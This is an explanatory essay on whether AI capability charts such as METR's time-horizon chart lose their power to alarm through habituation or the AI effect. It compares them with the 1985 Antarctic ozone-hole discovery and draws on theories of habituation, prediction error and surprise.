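# Habituation, the AI effect and the alarm value of AI capability charts

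## Why a steady chart might lose its power to alarm

A capability chart graphs what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do over time. The best-known one comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The line on METR's chart has climbed steeply for years. Some people hope that charts like this will alarm the public about the dangers of AI, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 alarmed people about damage to the atmosphere.

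NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018) write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the hole was "undoubtedly a total surprise". Researchers had expected the ozone layer to thin by only about 1% per decade worldwide, too little to detect for at least ten years. AI capability charts, by contrast, rise roughly as AI developers predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Most other people, including the general public, had expected slower progress.

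A chart that climbs on schedule might alarm people less with each update, for at least two reasons. People may stop reacting to something they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may decide, whenever a machine masters a task, that the task never took much intelligence, which AI researchers call the AI effect. It is an open question whether either happens with capability charts and, if so, how much less alarming the charts become.

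### Basic terms

Capability charts differ in what they put on the vertical axis. METR's chart uses the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at a software task that takes a human expert two hours, though the model usually finishes sooner. Similarly, a swimming teacher might record the longest distance a pupil can cover each month. A binary chart is much less detailed because it shows only whether something happened in each period, such as whether a lake froze each winter.

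Salience is how readily something stands out and comes to mind. A smoke alarm at night is far more salient than the hum of a refrigerator. Alarm value is how much a signal raises people's attention to a danger, their concern about it, or their support for action. Something can be salient without having alarm value, such as a neighbour's bright pink house.

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Someone who moves into a house beside a railway wakes at every train for the first week and sleeps through them by the second month. *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) excludes any decline caused by dulled senses or tired muscles from its definition, but the sleeper's hearing is unchanged. The definition also concerns motor responses to sensory stimulation, which differ greatly from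 a voter's reaction to a graph, so applying the idea to charts is an analogy that needs its own evidence. If a freight train sounds its horn one night and the sleeper then starts waking to the ordinary trains again, the return of that response is called dishabituation.

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. Speech recognition was once a central problem of AI research, yet few people who dictate a message to a phone feel they are using an intelligent machine. The effect is easiest to see with a milestone, a task that people name in advance as a sign of machine intelligence, such as winning at chess.

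Surprise can be measured by prediction error, the gap between what a person expected and what happened. The error is large for a bus that comes forty minutes late and close to zero for one that comes on time. A smooth line on a chart can still produce large prediction errors. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an example. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

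### Four responses to a warning

When people say that the public "ignored" a warning, they may mean that few people noticed it, believed it, were worried by it, or supported acting on it. These responses often occur together, but a warning can stop producing one of them and still produce the others.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes screenshots of METR's chart as "posted and reposted to death" on X. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, the journalist Thompson (2026) supposes that readers may have seen it "once, or several thousand times". Such repetition could cause habituation, but mainly among people who follow AI closely. The chart can still be new to other people. Transformer also cites a Google DeepMind engineer who considers it "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously.

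A person can doubt a chart's measurements, or accept them and doubt what others infer from them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that one plausible kind of systematic error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Someone could therefore reasonably trust the slope while doubting every individual horizon estimate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* similarly advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current position. The measurements have also become harder to make. In May 2026 METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it released an update with much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows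 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

People can notice a chart without believing it, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is a clear example. It compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's measure with what AI companies report from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Readers who accept Naam's argument will be less alarmed by the next chart, but not because of habituation or the AI effect.

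Many people also believe the chart without worrying about it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that techno-optimists and people who fear catastrophe both cite METR's chart, the optimists as proof that machines with general human ability are close. AI companies have competed for the highest scores on it. A steeper line is good news for the optimists and the companies, so a survey that found them calm would be no evidence that the chart had lost its power to alarm.

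Worry and support for action do not always go together. Drivers fasten their seat belts without fear and would still support seat-belt laws if asked. Frightened people may oppose a policy because they think it useless or too expensive. Even in the ozone case, Bhartia and McPeters think it arguable that the hole did not directly influence the signing of the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, though they have no doubt it helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out.

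### How habituation and the AI effect differ

Habituation weakens people's response to a signal, while the AI effect makes them think the signal means less. Someone used to sleeping beside a railway no longer wakes when a train passes, but would still agree that a train can kill. A person under the AI effect may study every new chart with interest and conclude each time that the latest ability is only computation.

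Habituation and the AI effect are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a person's alarm at a chart equals *m* × *r*, where *m* is the danger they think the chart indicates and *r* is how strongly they react to each unit of danger. If *m* is 10 and *r* is 1, their alarm is 10. Now suppose a new chart shows that AI abilities have doubled, and the danger they indicate has doubled too. A person who has habituated may accept that *m* is now 20 but react half as strongly, so their alarm is 20 × 0.5 = 10. A person under the AI effect may react as strongly as before but dismiss the new abilities, so *m* stays at 10 and their alarm is 10 × 1 = 10. A pollster who asks only "how alarmed are you?" would record no change in either person.

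Distinguishing habituation from the AI effect requires evidence about what triggers the decline in alarm and what reverses it. *Learning in Plants*, a review that covers habituation in organisms without a brain, lists two standard features of habituation that help. A habituated response recovers after a long break from the stimulus and returns after a strong new stimulus, and the AI effect implies neither.

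| Observation | If habituation is at work | If the AI effect is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees a capability chart for the first time | Full reaction | Weak reaction, because machines already have the abilities on it |
| The person sees no charts for a year, then sees one | Reaction recovers | Reaction stays weak |
| A strong, unfamiliar warning comes just before the next chart | Reaction recovers | Little change |
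| The person rates how much intelligence a task takes, before and after a machine does it | Same rating | Lower rating afterwards |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. People who use a new ability every day both see it often and learn how it works, so repeated exposure could cause habituation and the AI effect at the same time. A strong new warning may also contain new information, in which case a rise in alarm after it might just be a response to that information.

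People also dispute whether the AI effect is a mistake. If a machine wins at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, people learn that chess can be won by a method that little resembles human thought. It is then sensible for them to lower their estimate of what a chess victory proves. This becomes a bias when they lower the estimate because a machine succeeded, whatever the method, or when they use the lower estimate to dismiss a danger that exists whether or not the machine is called intelligent, such as a program that breaks into computer networks.

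A shifting baseline is a standard of what is normal that moves with recent experience, so a person who once marvelled at a one-hour time horizon comes to regard twelve hours as ordinary. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, has the opposite effect. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, but a person who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line expects them to grow only fourfold. That person will be surprised repeatedly by a steady trend, and may stay alarmed for longer.

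### What would count for and against the claim

The testable claim is that a capability chart that rises steadily, and that people have expected or seen before, does less to raise attention, concern or support for action than an equally important sudden change would. The comparison must hold importance equal because sudden changes are often worse news as well. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that the mood around METR's chart went from "feverish to panicked" when the trend sped up. That fits the claim, but a faster trend should worry readers even if they have not habituated. The word "feverish" also suggests that months of steady growth had not dulled people's concern.

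Experiments would support the claim most clearly if they showed that the same facts alarm people less on repeated viewing, or less when presented as a gradual curve than as an abrupt change. If people rated milestones lower after machines reached them, that would support the part of the claim that rests on the AI effect. Evidence that concern rose along with the charts over several years, or that the people with the most exposure remained the most worried, would count against the claim. There is anecdotal evidence of the latter. Coast FM reports that Joel Becker, a METR researcher who works with these measurements, had stopped paying into a pension and told Sky News that the situation was serious. But people who worry about AI are more likely to take such a job, so Becker's case is weak evidence about the effect of exposure.

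Evidence that charts don't alarm even first-time viewers would also undercut the claim, because the charts would have no alarm value to lose. The remedy would then be to explain the charts better, since showing them less often would change nothing.

A flat result can also come from people who were already highly concerned. Someone who expected the newest point on the chart has little reason to change their mind when it appears. If a study reports only the change in concern, and not its level, readers can mistake these people for people who dismissed the warning.

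The evidence comes from several fields, each covering part of the claim. The ozone record documents a real warning that had political consequences, but it is a single case. Theories of learning predict when responses should fade, and experiments on repeated warnings and on graphs of slow change can isolate the effects of repetition and abruptness, usually over minutes or weeks. Forecasting records show whether AI progress was expected, and by whom. Historical judgements of milestones bear on the AI effect, and experiments that tell people about AI advances measure how the news changes their views. Opinion surveys track attention and concern over years, the period that matters most for a public warning, but their results also reflect job losses, elections and other events.

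## The ozone hole of 1985 as a case of surprise

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise to the layer and destroy it. In May 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had disappeared. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited CFC production.

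The discovery of the ozone hole was a surprise, but the hole had other advantages as a warning, and some governments had acted before anyone knew of it. Popular accounts often give a simpler story, in which the discovery led to international action. Moseman, in *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*, calls it a "bolt from the blue" that spurred the international response. If surprise was the main reason the warning was so powerful, a capability chart that climbs on schedule lacks that advantage.

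### How large the surprise was

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units (DU). According to the British Antarctic Survey's *Antarctic Ozone*, the air above a given spot holds 300 DU on average, which would make a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at sea-level pressure.

Models of the early 1980s predicted a worldwide ozone loss of about 1% per decade, or roughly 3 DU. They also predicted that the damage would appear first at an altitude of about 40 km, where there is little ozone to lose. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, pointed out that these forecasts came from models of a single column of air at 30° north, about the latitude of Cairo, and that scientists often accepted the results by default as estimates for the whole planet.

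At Halley, the British station at 76° south, the normal October ozone value between 1956 and 1975 was about 300 DU, according to the British Antarctic Survey. By 1983 the monthly average had fallen below 200 DU, according to the University of Reading. Halley had therefore lost about 100 DU, more than 30 times the 3 DU loss that the models predicted over roughly the same time. This somewhat overstates the models' error, because it compares one place in its worst season with a global annual average. Still, no model of ozone chemistry had predicted a change of this size anywhere, as Hartmann, Watson and colleagues report in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*.

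Antarctic springtime ozone declined over several years. Hartmann and colleagues give satellite averages for October between 70° and 80° south: 333 DU in 1979, then 270, 266, 283, 245 and, in 1984, 240. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, wrote that springtime ozone had "decreased smoothly" since about 1975. The British Antarctic Survey says that signs of the decline are visible in the data from 1976, but only to someone who knows what to look for. In 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three discoverers, prepared a graph for an open day to reassure visitors that ozone levels had not changed in 20 years. That was true of the year as a whole, although the spring values seemed to be falling.

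The ozone hole was a fairly steady trend that most people heard about all at once. If Halley's scientists had published a new point every October from 1976, newspaper readers might have seen only a wobbly line that dipped a little further in most years. AI capability charts reach the public that way, one point at a time. The ozone hole shows that a steady trend can shock people, but it did so after years in which nobody was watching it.

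### What happened to NASA's readings

NASA had satellites measuring ozone over Antarctica throughout this period, so people asked why it had not found the hole first. The usual explanation, that NASA's software threw away the low readings as errors, is wrong in an important respect.

The statistician Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story and printed a reply from Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team. The software marked any reading below 180 DU as possibly wrong, because nobody had ever made a reliable measurement that low, but it deleted nothing. In mid-1984, while processing the data for October 1983, the team noticed a sudden jump in marked readings. They suspected a fault in the instrument and checked it against the ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting 300 DU where the satellite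 showed less than 180. The satellite was right, and the station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

Bhartia and McPeters recount that the next October's data from the South Pole matched the satellite's, and that the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in December 1984, five months before the Halley paper appeared. McPeters blames the myth on a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on the TV programme *NOVA*.

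The myth is partly true. NASA's method compared each reading with a set of standard ozone profiles, the lowest of which contained 200 DU, so it could not process much lower values reliably until the team added new profiles. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's article *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman says that NASA had marked about 70% of that October's data and that nobody was looking. The conference summary is good evidence that someone was looking, since the team wrote it before Farman's paper came out. Schmidt, who admits he often repeated the myth, now blames poor communication between research groups. In October 1983, Shanklin had written to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm Halley's low values, but the letter went to an office that worked with balloons and rockets.

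Almost everyone who saw the low readings doubted them at first. Farman suspected the instrument at Halley until a replacement gave the same results in late 1982, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. Shigeru Chubachi presented low values from the Japanese station Syowa at a conference in 1984 but attracted little notice. Even after the British team accepted the measurements, Shanklin thought the decline might be limited to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest", according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

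A surprise can delay a warning, because people are more likely to blame the instrument the further a reading lies from what they expect. In the ozone case, it took independent measurements to settle the matter. A capability chart that rises as predicted has an advantage as a warning, because its readers have less reason to think the newest point is a mistake.

### How the hole became a public image

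The first picture of the ozone loss was a graph. *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) describes how the British team compressed the time axis, which made the decline look steeper than in an earlier draft. Farman wanted even a lay reader to understand the point at a glance. Scientists reacted quickly, but few news outlets seem to have noticed the work, and even fewer the graph. Grevsmühl thinks this was partly because the graph showed measurements from one remote place.

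NASA's satellite data produced a very different picture, a map of the southern hemisphere with a large patch of low ozone over Antarctica. Pawan Bhartia of NASA showed it at a conference in Prague in August 1985. Rowland borrowed a copy and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. Magazines and newspapers around the world later published similar images. In *The Creation of Global Imaginaries*, Grevsmühl argues that such maps turned a local finding into a global risk.

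The *New York Times* article also introduced the public to the word "hole", which Rowland had coined some months earlier, according to Schmidt. The word is a metaphor for the area where ozone is below 220 Dobson units (DU), as NASA Earth Observatory explains, and the hole still contained 100 DU at its deepest point in 2008. Unlike "a seasonal decline in total column ozone", "hole" suggests that something has broken and is letting danger in.

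The finding was most surprising in May, when the graph appeared, but the press largely passed it over. It became famous in November, when the map appeared and specialists had already known about the finding for half a year. This rough comparison suggests that surprise alone did not capture the public's attention. But the map also provided new evidence, confirming the British measurements and showing that the loss covered a continent, so its visual form cannot fully explain the attention.

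The link to skin cancer made people fear for their own health. Interviewed in Hansen's *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012), Bhartia recalls that people thought the hole "could kill us, give us cancer". The hole itself threatened very few of them, because the severe loss lasted about two months a year and occurred mostly over Antarctica. In the middle latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live, Bhartia puts the loss between 1970 and 1990 at about 5%. People still had reason to fear what might happen if the damage spread.

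In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar tries to explain why the ozone hole gripped people and global warming did not. He argues that the ozone threat matched simple metaphors that people already knew from popular culture. In a passage that Bonta (2023) quotes, he describes the main one as "penetration", in which deadly rays pour through a damaged shield. He also says that ozone loss caused a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate, concrete risk that mattered in everyday life. Global warming caused no such sense of crisis, and no comparable metaphor explains why an invisible gas should slowly change the weather.

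Interviews with Americans give this argument some support. Kempton, in *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*, found that people tried to understand global warming by fitting it into ideas they already had, including ozone depletion, and that this led to many of their misconceptions. The ozone hole had evidently become familiar enough to serve as a model for other dangers. But these interviews took place after years of publicity, so they cannot show that the idea was easy to grasp in 1985. It is also much easier to find a fitting metaphor for a warning once it has succeeded. A stronger test would have been to predict, before the public reacted, which of several new dangers would catch on.

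### Whether surprise produced the treaty

The order of events complicates the popular story.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland and Molina warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| By 1978 | The United States, Canada and Sweden ban CFCs as spray-can propellants |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which promotes research and cooperation but sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues publish the Halley measurements |
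| November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints NASA's map |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |

The bans of the 1970s and the Vienna Convention both came before the hole was public knowledge, so surprise at the hole cannot explain them. Three governments restricted a profitable product because of a forecast, with no clear evidence that any ozone had yet been lost.

These early measures were weak, though. Outside the United States, doubts about the theory and the lack of clear evidence prevented significant restrictions, according to EBSCO. In the United States, the spray-can ban may even have reassured people too much. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes the *New Yorker* writer Paul Brodeur, who found that most Americans believed the calamity "had been averted". Four years after the ban, Rowland showed Brodeur a report that a CFC company had invested $10 million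 in a new plant, and complained of being back at "Square One". Concern had faded, but not necessarily through habituation, since people who think a problem has been solved have a good reason to stop worrying. The revival of concern after 1985 is likewise poor evidence of dishabituation, because the hole was also proof that the problem remained.

Even the scientists who mapped the hole have given different accounts of its influence on the treaty. In 2012 Bhartia told Hansen that the discovery "ultimately led to" the Montreal Protocol and that policymakers had needed little persuasion. Six years later, Bhartia and McPeters thought it arguable that the hole had not directly influenced the signing. The two statements are compatible if the hole influenced the treaty indirectly, by changing the public mood during the negotiations, but they give very different impressions of how much a surprise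 can achieve.

The main reason to doubt a direct influence is that nobody had yet proved what caused the hole. Hartmann and colleagues describe three competing theories: CFCs and related chemicals might be destroying the ozone, a change in the winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below, or solar activity might be producing nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. Each had different implications for policy, since a ban on CFCs would not prevent ozone loss caused by solar activity. Mervis reported at the time, in *NSF Seeks Data to Fill Ozone Hole*, that officials at the US National Science Foundation called for more research and played down the immediate danger. The decisive evidence for chlorine came from NASA's research flights over Antarctica in 1987, which were still under way when governments signed the treaty on 16 September.

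The hole could have put pressure on politicians, who often act before a cause is certain, even though a careful negotiator could not have presented it as proof that CFCs were harmful. An unexplained hole may have been more frightening than an explained one, because nobody could predict how far it would spread. The dates alone do not show how much this pressure mattered.

In Germany, at least, the public seems to have become alarmed only after the signing. Schröder, in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, writes that Germans did not grasp how serious the situation was until late November 1987, when the magazine *Der Spiegel* put a black hole and a giant spray can on its cover. If so, the cover could have helped Germans to accept the treaty and later to support stricter limits, but it came too late to have led Germany to negotiate the treaty.

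### Other explanations

CFCs were unusually easy to regulate. A small number of chemical companies made them, so governments knew whom to bargain with. After some initial resistance, those companies were willing and able to produce substitutes. Consumers gave up very little, because a refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different gas. These facts help explain why a treaty was possible. They explain its timing less well, since the number of producers was already known in 1978, but progress on substitutes could account for some of the change between 1978 and 1987.

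People already feared cancer before 1985, but the danger now appeared larger, which makes the effect of surprise particularly hard to isolate. If the models had correctly predicted in 1975 that a third of Antarctica's springtime ozone would disappear within ten years, the 1985 measurements would have surprised nobody. They would still have been terrible news, and governments might have acted sooner because they had more time to prepare. The actual hole was both worse than expected and bad in itself, so some of the alarm that people attribute to surprise must have been a reasonable response to the loss of ozone.

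A later episode suggests that ozone warnings could prompt political action without a newly discovered hole. In early 1992 NASA warned that a hole might open over the northern hemisphere. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), the US Senate voted 96 to 0 to demand a faster phase-out of CFCs, and President George H. W. Bush moved the deadline for a complete ban from 2000 to the end of 1995. By late February satellite data showed that the danger had passed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, presented the episode as scaremongering, but that does not change the vote count or the new deadline.

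By 1992 the public had been seeing pictures of the Antarctic hole for more than six years. If repetition had weakened the warning, a forecast of another hole should have drawn little response. The senators' unanimous vote is modest evidence against that idea, although it shows little about how worried ordinary people were. The forecast danger was also above American voters rather than Antarctica, so the warning was partly new and much more personal.

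The ozone hole is usually compared with global warming, but the two differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of surprise. Global warming is gradual, scientists expected it, it has no single image like the hole, and its harms seem less personal. It is also far more expensive to stop, because the whole economy runs on fossil fuels, while only a few industries depended on CFCs. Any of these differences could explain the weaker response to it. Experiments can separate them by changing one feature of a warning and holding the others fixed.

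In the ozone case, a surprising measurement and a vivid picture appeared within about six months of each other, and both were more alarming because people already feared cancer. The earlier spray-can bans disprove the claim that governments act on an environmental danger only after a shock. But this one case cannot show how much weaker the 1987 treaty would have been if the models had correctly predicted ozone levels over Antarctica.

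## What theories of habituation and surprise predict for a steady curve

Theories of learning make more exact predictions about surprise than the ozone case allows, but their predictions conflict for a curve that rises steadily. Some predict that people stop reacting once they expect the next point, and others that people react more as the danger grows. People's reaction also depends heavily on whether they notice that a time horizon has doubled or how many hours it has gained.

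### The standard features of habituation

In 1966 the psychologists Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine features of habituation, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises. Catharine Rankin and other specialists met in 2007 to revise the list. Their paper, *Habituation revisited* (2009), made minor changes and added a tenth feature, habituation that lasts for hours, days or weeks.

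A habituating response usually weakens fastest at the start. One that begins at 100 and loses 30% with each exposure falls to 70, 49 and 34. It recovers at least partly when the exposures pause, but after several rounds of decline and recovery it fades more quickly. If concern about AI works this way, someone who worries for a week after the first striking chart might worry for only a day or two after the fifth.

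Frequent repetition makes a response fade faster, but the response also recovers faster. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, discusses an experiment that exposed rats to startling stimuli at different rates and then gave them all the same test. The rats that had received the stimuli less often startled less in the test. By analogy, a chart that appears every few months might lose its effect for longer than one that appears constantly on social media for a week.

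Responses to strong stimuli decline more slowly, and responses to very intense stimuli may not measurably decline at all. A chart that frightens someone should therefore keep its effect longer than one they find mildly interesting. Habituation is also partly specific to the stimulus, so a response that has faded for one tone is stronger for a different tone. It is unclear how this applies to a capability chart, because each update looks almost the same as the last but contains a new point.

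Dishabituation seems to need a fairly strong stimulus. In Stahlman (2011), crabs had stopped withdrawing from the image of a predator. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels did not significantly restore the response, but a 50-second noise at 95 decibels did. A stimulus that restores a response also loses its effect with repetition. If people react to charts as the crabs did to the image, a serious cyberattack by an AI system might renew their interest in the next chart, but a fifth such attack would do less.

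### When repetition strengthens a response

Repetition can also make a response stronger, which psychologists call sensitisation. A dripping tap that is easy to ignore at midnight may be unbearable by three in the morning. According to dual-process theory, habituation and sensitisation happen at the same time, and the response depends on the balance between them.

Gershman offers a single explanation for both. An animal that keeps receiving a signal has to judge whether its source is dangerous. In Gershman's model, the animal estimates how intense the source is and responds according to the probability that the true intensity is above a danger threshold:

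*y* = Φ((*x* − *ψ*) / *σ*)

Here *y* is the strength of the response, from 0 to 1, *x* is the animal's best estimate of the intensity, *ψ* is the danger threshold, and *σ* is the animal's uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. The function Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the animal estimates the intensity at 0.3. If its uncertainty is 0.4, the response is 0.31. Repetition gives the animal more evidence, and once its uncertainty has fallen to 0.1, the response is 0.02. If the estimate is instead 0.7, which is above the threshold, the same fall in uncertainty raises the response from 0.69 to 0.98. Repetition therefore weakens the response when it makes the animal surer that it is safe, and strengthens it when it makes the animal surer that it is in danger.

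Applied to charts, this model predicts that a steady curve could first lose alarm value and later gain it. Someone might see no danger in AI systems that complete ten-minute tasks, and care less with each new chart. If the curve later passes a level they consider dangerous, each further chart would increase their alarm. People have different thresholds, so the same chart could calm one reader and frighten another. However, Gershman tested the model only by simulating known features of habituation.

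Some evidence suggests that people become sensitised to real disasters. *Association Between Repeated Exposure to Hurricanes and Mental Health* followed a representative sample of Florida residents through Hurricane Irma in 2017 and Hurricane Michael in 2018. Greater exposure to the storms, including through the media, was associated with more mental health problems and more difficulty at work and in social life. Earlier studies of natural hazards had suggested habituation. However, hurricanes destroy homes, whereas habituation concerns stimuli that repeat without consequence. The findings on media exposure are more relevant to charts, though people who are already distressed may also watch more coverage.

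### Prediction error and learning

The Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed that people and animals form an expectation of a repeated stimulus and respond in proportion to how far the stimulus differs from it. Comparator theories like this one predict that a chart loses its effect once people can guess the next point, however high that point is.

Sokolov never put the idea into equations. The best-known equation for prediction error comes from a theory of learning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It describes how an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food:

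Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − *V*)

*V* is how strongly the animal expects the outcome, given all the cues present, and *λ* (lambda) is the strongest expectation the outcome can support. Their difference, *λ* − *V*, is the prediction error. *α* (alpha) reflects how salient the cue is, and *β* (beta) reflects how readily the animal learns about that outcome. Δ*V* is the resulting change in expectation.

Suppose *λ* is 100, *α* times *β* is 0.5, and the animal starts with no expectation. Its expectation rises to 50 after one pairing of tone and food, to 75 after the second, and to 87.5 after the third. The animal learns half as much from each pairing as from the one before, because the error has halved. The rule also explains blocking, in which an animal that already knows a light predicts food perfectly learns almost nothing about a tone when the light and tone are then paired with food together. Similarly,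 people who already believe AI companies' forecasts may learn little from a chart that confirms them.

But an animal still responds after it has stopped learning. A dog that fully expects food after a bell salivates heavily when the bell rings, and a rat that fully expects a shock after a tone fears the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that an expected point will not *change* people's concern, which could remain high for years.

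The response to a repeated stimulus also depends on what follows it. Hall and Rodríguez point out in *Habituation and Conditioning* that conditioning also involves repeated stimuli, but with a second event regularly following each one. People who saw serious harm soon after each rise in the curve could learn to fear the next rise, while people who saw no effect on their lives would be more likely to habituate.

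### Measuring surprise

A common measure of surprise is surprisal:

*s* = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability a person assigned to an event before it happened, and *s* is their surprise in bits. The log₂ of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3. If a new model's time horizon falls in a range that one reader thought 90% likely and another thought 1% likely, the first reader's surprise is about 0.15 bits and the second's is about 6.6.

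Surprisal is one of 18 definitions of surprise that Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) identify in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*. They sort the definitions by whether they measure a failed prediction, the probability that the world has changed, a surprise adjusted for the person's confidence, or a change in beliefs. The same event can score very differently on these measures. The winning numbers in a lottery with 14 million possible draws have a surprisal of almost 24 bits, but they change nobody's view of the world. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) similarly criticises surprisal for equating unlikely events with unexpected ones and leaving out what people already know.

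Conversely, a chart can cause little surprise but an important change in beliefs. Suppose a reader thinks AI progress is equally likely to continue at its current pace or to slow down. A point on the trend has a 90% chance of appearing if progress is continuing and a 30% chance if it is slowing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, seeing that point should raise the reader's belief that progress is continuing from 50% to 75%.

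| Points on the trend so far | Belief that progress is continuing | Surprisal of the latest point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 0.74 bits |
| 2 | 90% | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 96% | 0.25 bits |

If this reader is afraid of continued progress, each point surprises them less and leaves them more worried. Their worry levels off as they become certain that progress is continuing. A survey that measured only their surprise would miss the increase in worry.

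### Ratios and amounts

Suppose AI systems' time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours in successive updates. Real results are less regular, but these numbers make it easier to compare three readers. The first expects the horizon to double each time. The second extends the latest step in a straight line, as people with exponential growth bias tend to do, and so expects 3 hours after seeing 1 and 2. The third always expects no change.

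| Actual horizon | Doubling reader expects | Straight-line reader expects | No-change reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The doubling reader is never surprised. The actual horizon is always a third higher than the straight-line reader expects and twice as high as the no-change reader expects. In hours, though, both errors double with each update, from 1 to 2 to 4 for the straight-line reader and from 2 to 4 to 8 for the no-change reader. These two readers are therefore as surprised by each update as by the last if people respond to ratios, and more surprised each time if people respond to amounts, even though the curve is steady.

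A reader who learned by the Rescorla–Wagner rule would never catch up with a steadily doubling horizon, because the rule adjusts expectations toward the latest level without learning the trend. The rule was not designed for forecasting, but it can be applied to a reader who starts by expecting 1 hour and corrects half of each error. They expect 1 hour when the horizon is 2, 1.5 when it is 4, 2.75 when it is 8, and about 5.4 when it is 16. The actual horizon ends up about three times as long as they expect.

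All these readers see every update. Someone who sees only the first two points might add an hour per update and expect 5 hours when the horizon is 16. Their proportional error does grow, because they don't see the later points that would correct it.

Surprisal depends on how uncertain people are, so it does not settle whether ratios or amounts matter. If a reader's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a wrong forecast adds about 0.72 × (error ÷ standard deviation)² bits of surprise, compared with a correct one. If the straight-line reader's standard deviation is always 2 hours, the three errors add about 0.2, 0.7 and 2.9 bits. If it is always a third of the forecast, every error adds 0.72 bits. Steady growth will therefore keep surprising people by the same amount if their uncertainty grows in proportion to their forecasts, but will surprise them more and more if their uncertainty stays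 the same in hours.

There are reasons to expect either response. Under the Weber–Fechner law, a classic finding about the senses, equal ratios feel like equal steps. Gershman's model accordingly uses a logarithmic scale for signals. People often think about prices this way, and notice an extra £5 on a £10 lunch more than on a £1,000 rent. But hours of work have practical meanings that brightness and loudness lack. If a certain cyberattack takes an expert 12 hours, the step from 8 to 16 hours matters much more than the step from 1 to 2.

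The chart's axis may also affect which kind of change people see. Each doubling adds the same height on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it adds twice as much as the doubling before.

### Signal value and forecast dangers

People also react to what an event suggests about the future, which Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, called its signal value. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but it caused enormous social and economic damage because people took it as a sign that worse accidents could follow. A train crash that kills many people may cause much less disturbance, because people think they understand trains. Signal value is highest for unfamiliar dangers that people dread.

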